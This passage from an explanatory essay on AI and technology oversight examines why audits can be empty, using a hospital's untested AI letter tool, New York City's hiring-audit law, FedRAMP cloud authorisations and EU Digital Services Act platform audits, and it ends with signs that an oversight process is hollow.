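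Neither theory implies that every audit is empty. When auditors' incentives were changed in the Gujarat experiment, they reported far more truthfully, and factories polluted less. An overseer therefore has to find out whether a particular audit reduces the harm it targets.

### Following the hospital's evidence back

Suppose the hospital never tested the tool itself. It bought the tool from a records company, which rents the model from a developer. A patient's family asks the board how it knows the letters are safe, and someone traces the board's answer back to its source.

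1. The board relied on its AI committee, which had rated the tool low-risk.
2. The committee relied on a purchasing form and did not read any letters.
3. The purchasing officer had ticked "clinically validated" because the records company supplied a SOC 2 report and a statement that it tests every new version.
4. The auditor who wrote the SOC 2 report had confirmed only that a manager at the records company approved the test results, and the report excluded the developer.
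5. The manager had approved the results mainly because the developer reported high scores on medical exam questions.
6. The developer had run those tests itself. None involved discharge letters, and its terms tell customers to check the model's accuracy for their own purposes.

The last step sends the family's question back to the hospital. Everyone in the chain may have told the truth, but nobody counted omissions.

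A long chain of overseers can provide little evidence if they all rely on the same source. The board, the committee, the purchasing officer, the auditor and the manager all depended on the developer's tests, which could not have revealed an omission in a discharge letter. If each had examined the tool independently, with an even chance of noticing a serious fault, all five would have missed it only about 3% of the time. Even a check of 300 drafts that found no omissions would have given the board better evidence, although it would have shown only that the rate of omissions was below one in 100.

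At a meeting in December 2023, Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the Justice Department and the outside assessor. But a former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors, both hired and paid by Microsoft, had privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

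### New York's hiring law

Rules can also leave out the systems that are hardest to oversee. The American bank guidance SR 26-2, for example, excludes generative AI. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers decide whether it covers them.

The law applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check every year whether the software's results differ by sex or racial group, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying shaped this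 definition.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why the students found nothing. An employer might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its software was not covered. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden an unfavourable audit, notified applicants by email, or posted the documents where the students did not find them. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that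 is exempt from one that is breaking the law.

The published results looked suspiciously good. Auditors report an *impact ratio*, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many products, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them.

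An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it. Publishing it could help applicants sue for discrimination. But the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city is unlikely to impose it if nobody complains.

Even the published audits had gaps. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 they could find by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a disparity. Suppose software selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so that women's selection rate is 0.9 times men's. If it also selects 40 of 200 applicants whose sex is unknown, and all 200 are women, the true ratio is about 0.76. Cen and Alur add that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent the software, and Wright and colleagues note that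 employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city told one caller to complain to the employer.

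The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. In earlier testimony, it had acknowledged that it was not an expert in AI and had received no new resources to make up for this. That could explain why it missed faults in technical reports, but not why it did not receive complaints.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The 17 potential violations the comptroller found therefore show that the city checked published audits badly, but they provide no estimate of how many employers should have published an audit and did not.

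### Annual audits of platforms

The Digital Services Act makes it harder for platforms to exempt themselves from audits, because the European Commission decides which ones are large enough to need one every year. But the auditors use methods designed for a different kind of system.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The audits followed ISAE 3000, the general standard for checking things other than financial accounts. Under this standard, auditors read documents, interview staff, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. These methods suit an accounting system, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. But a ranking system treats every user differently and responds to what they do, so a check at one moment cannot establish what the system shows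 a 14-year-old over several weeks.

Solarova and colleagues found that auditors assessed the same legal duties inconsistently and often in little technical depth. One reason is that the Act does not define phrases such as "plain and intelligible language", so platforms and auditors set their own benchmarks, much as the employers Edelman studied did.

Auditors can also end up relying on a platform's own unreliable information. Solarova and colleagues cite an experiment with TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gave users an explanation would have missed that these explanations were false. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and recording what the platform shows them, which would reveal whether its explanations are true.

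Researchers are a second check on the largest platforms, which the Act requires to let qualified researchers study their public data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026. X is challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join X's case.

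The Commission has also punished failures to prevent harm. The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* describes a €550 million fine in July 2026 over unsafe, counterfeit and prohibited goods. These cases show that the Act can do more than produce paperwork. But the findings against Meta came from an investigation opened in April 2024, so users faced the scams for years while the Commission gathered evidence.

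These audits do not cover the city's flood warnings, but the Act requires platforms to assess threats to public security. The city could therefore ask its platform to cover emergency warnings in the next assessment. If the platform refused, the city might not be able to sue, because the courts have not settled whether anyone except regulators can enforce the Act (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

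The city could gather its own evidence sooner. It might ask 100 volunteers in each district to install software that records whether a practice warning appears on their screens. If the warning reached 60% of volunteers in most districts but only 35% of those by the river, the city would know where to send text messages or put up sirens. Unlike the city's random survey, the recordings would not depend on people's memories. But volunteers may use the platform more than other residents, so the city should compare the two sets of results.

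### The case for starting weak

Wright and colleagues defend the New York law despite its flaws. They think its main benefit may be to make employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. A weak law can also give auditors practice and regulators a reason to hire experts, and it may pass in a legislature that would reject a strict one.

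New York has since strengthened its enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its new commissioner has made automated decisions an early focus. Peers reports that in August 2026 the European Commission extended its strictest rules to ChatGPT, classing it as a very large search engine.

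Oversight can also weaken, as it has at FedRAMP. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade, while it approves cloud products at a record pace. The agency that houses FedRAMP now says its role is to give other agencies enough information to judge a product's security, not to judge whether the product is secure enough. Those other agencies often lack the staff to make that judgment.

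A weak process is more likely to be a first step if each round of work lets the overseer check something it could not check before, if a date or event triggers stricter rules, and if the process does not replace a stronger existing check. By these standards, New York has made more progress on skills than on scope. The department agreed to carry out 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of published audits. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, though its new leadership might reverse that decision.

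More staff will not solve this problem as long as employers decide whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, no matter how much weight the employer gives the result. They also want employers to file audits in one public register, where a missing report would be easier to notice.

### Signs of empty oversight

A process that has never refused anything deserves suspicion. Suppose the hospital's AI committee has reviewed 40 products and approved them all without conditions. If one product in ten deserved a refusal, the chance that none of the 40 did would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The explanation may be innocent, such as weak vendors withdrawing before the vote, so the board should count withdrawals and required changes as well as refusals. It should also check whether refusals last. FedRAMP turned GCC High away in 2023,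 then authorised it 14 months later without settling the dispute over the diagrams.

Every exception should have a named owner and an end date, and the system should switch off on that date unless someone senior to the owner renews the exception. The border agency might start using the foreign scores in a one-year trial while it waits for the other state to explain what they mean. If the official who runs the trial has renewed it three times without receiving the explanation, the trial has become the agency's policy.

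The overseer should also tell the people who bear the risk what nobody has verified. When FedRAMP authorised GCC High, it attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks, but the people whose records the service holds were unlikely to see it. Some evaluators now publish a description of what the AI company made them leave out. The hospital could tell physicians, in a line on each draft, that nobody has tested whether the model reads scanned letters, so that they know to open those letters themselves. The border agency may have to keep its methods from travellers, but it can tell the courts and the ombudsman who hear travellers' complaints that nobody on its side has examined the system.

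Overseers can also test the process, as the comptroller's staff did with their calls to the complaints line. The hospital's board could send its committee an application for an invented product, with an expired certificate and a test report that doesn't cover discharge letters. If the committee approves it, the board should reopen the committee's earlier approvals, starting with the products that could do the most harm.
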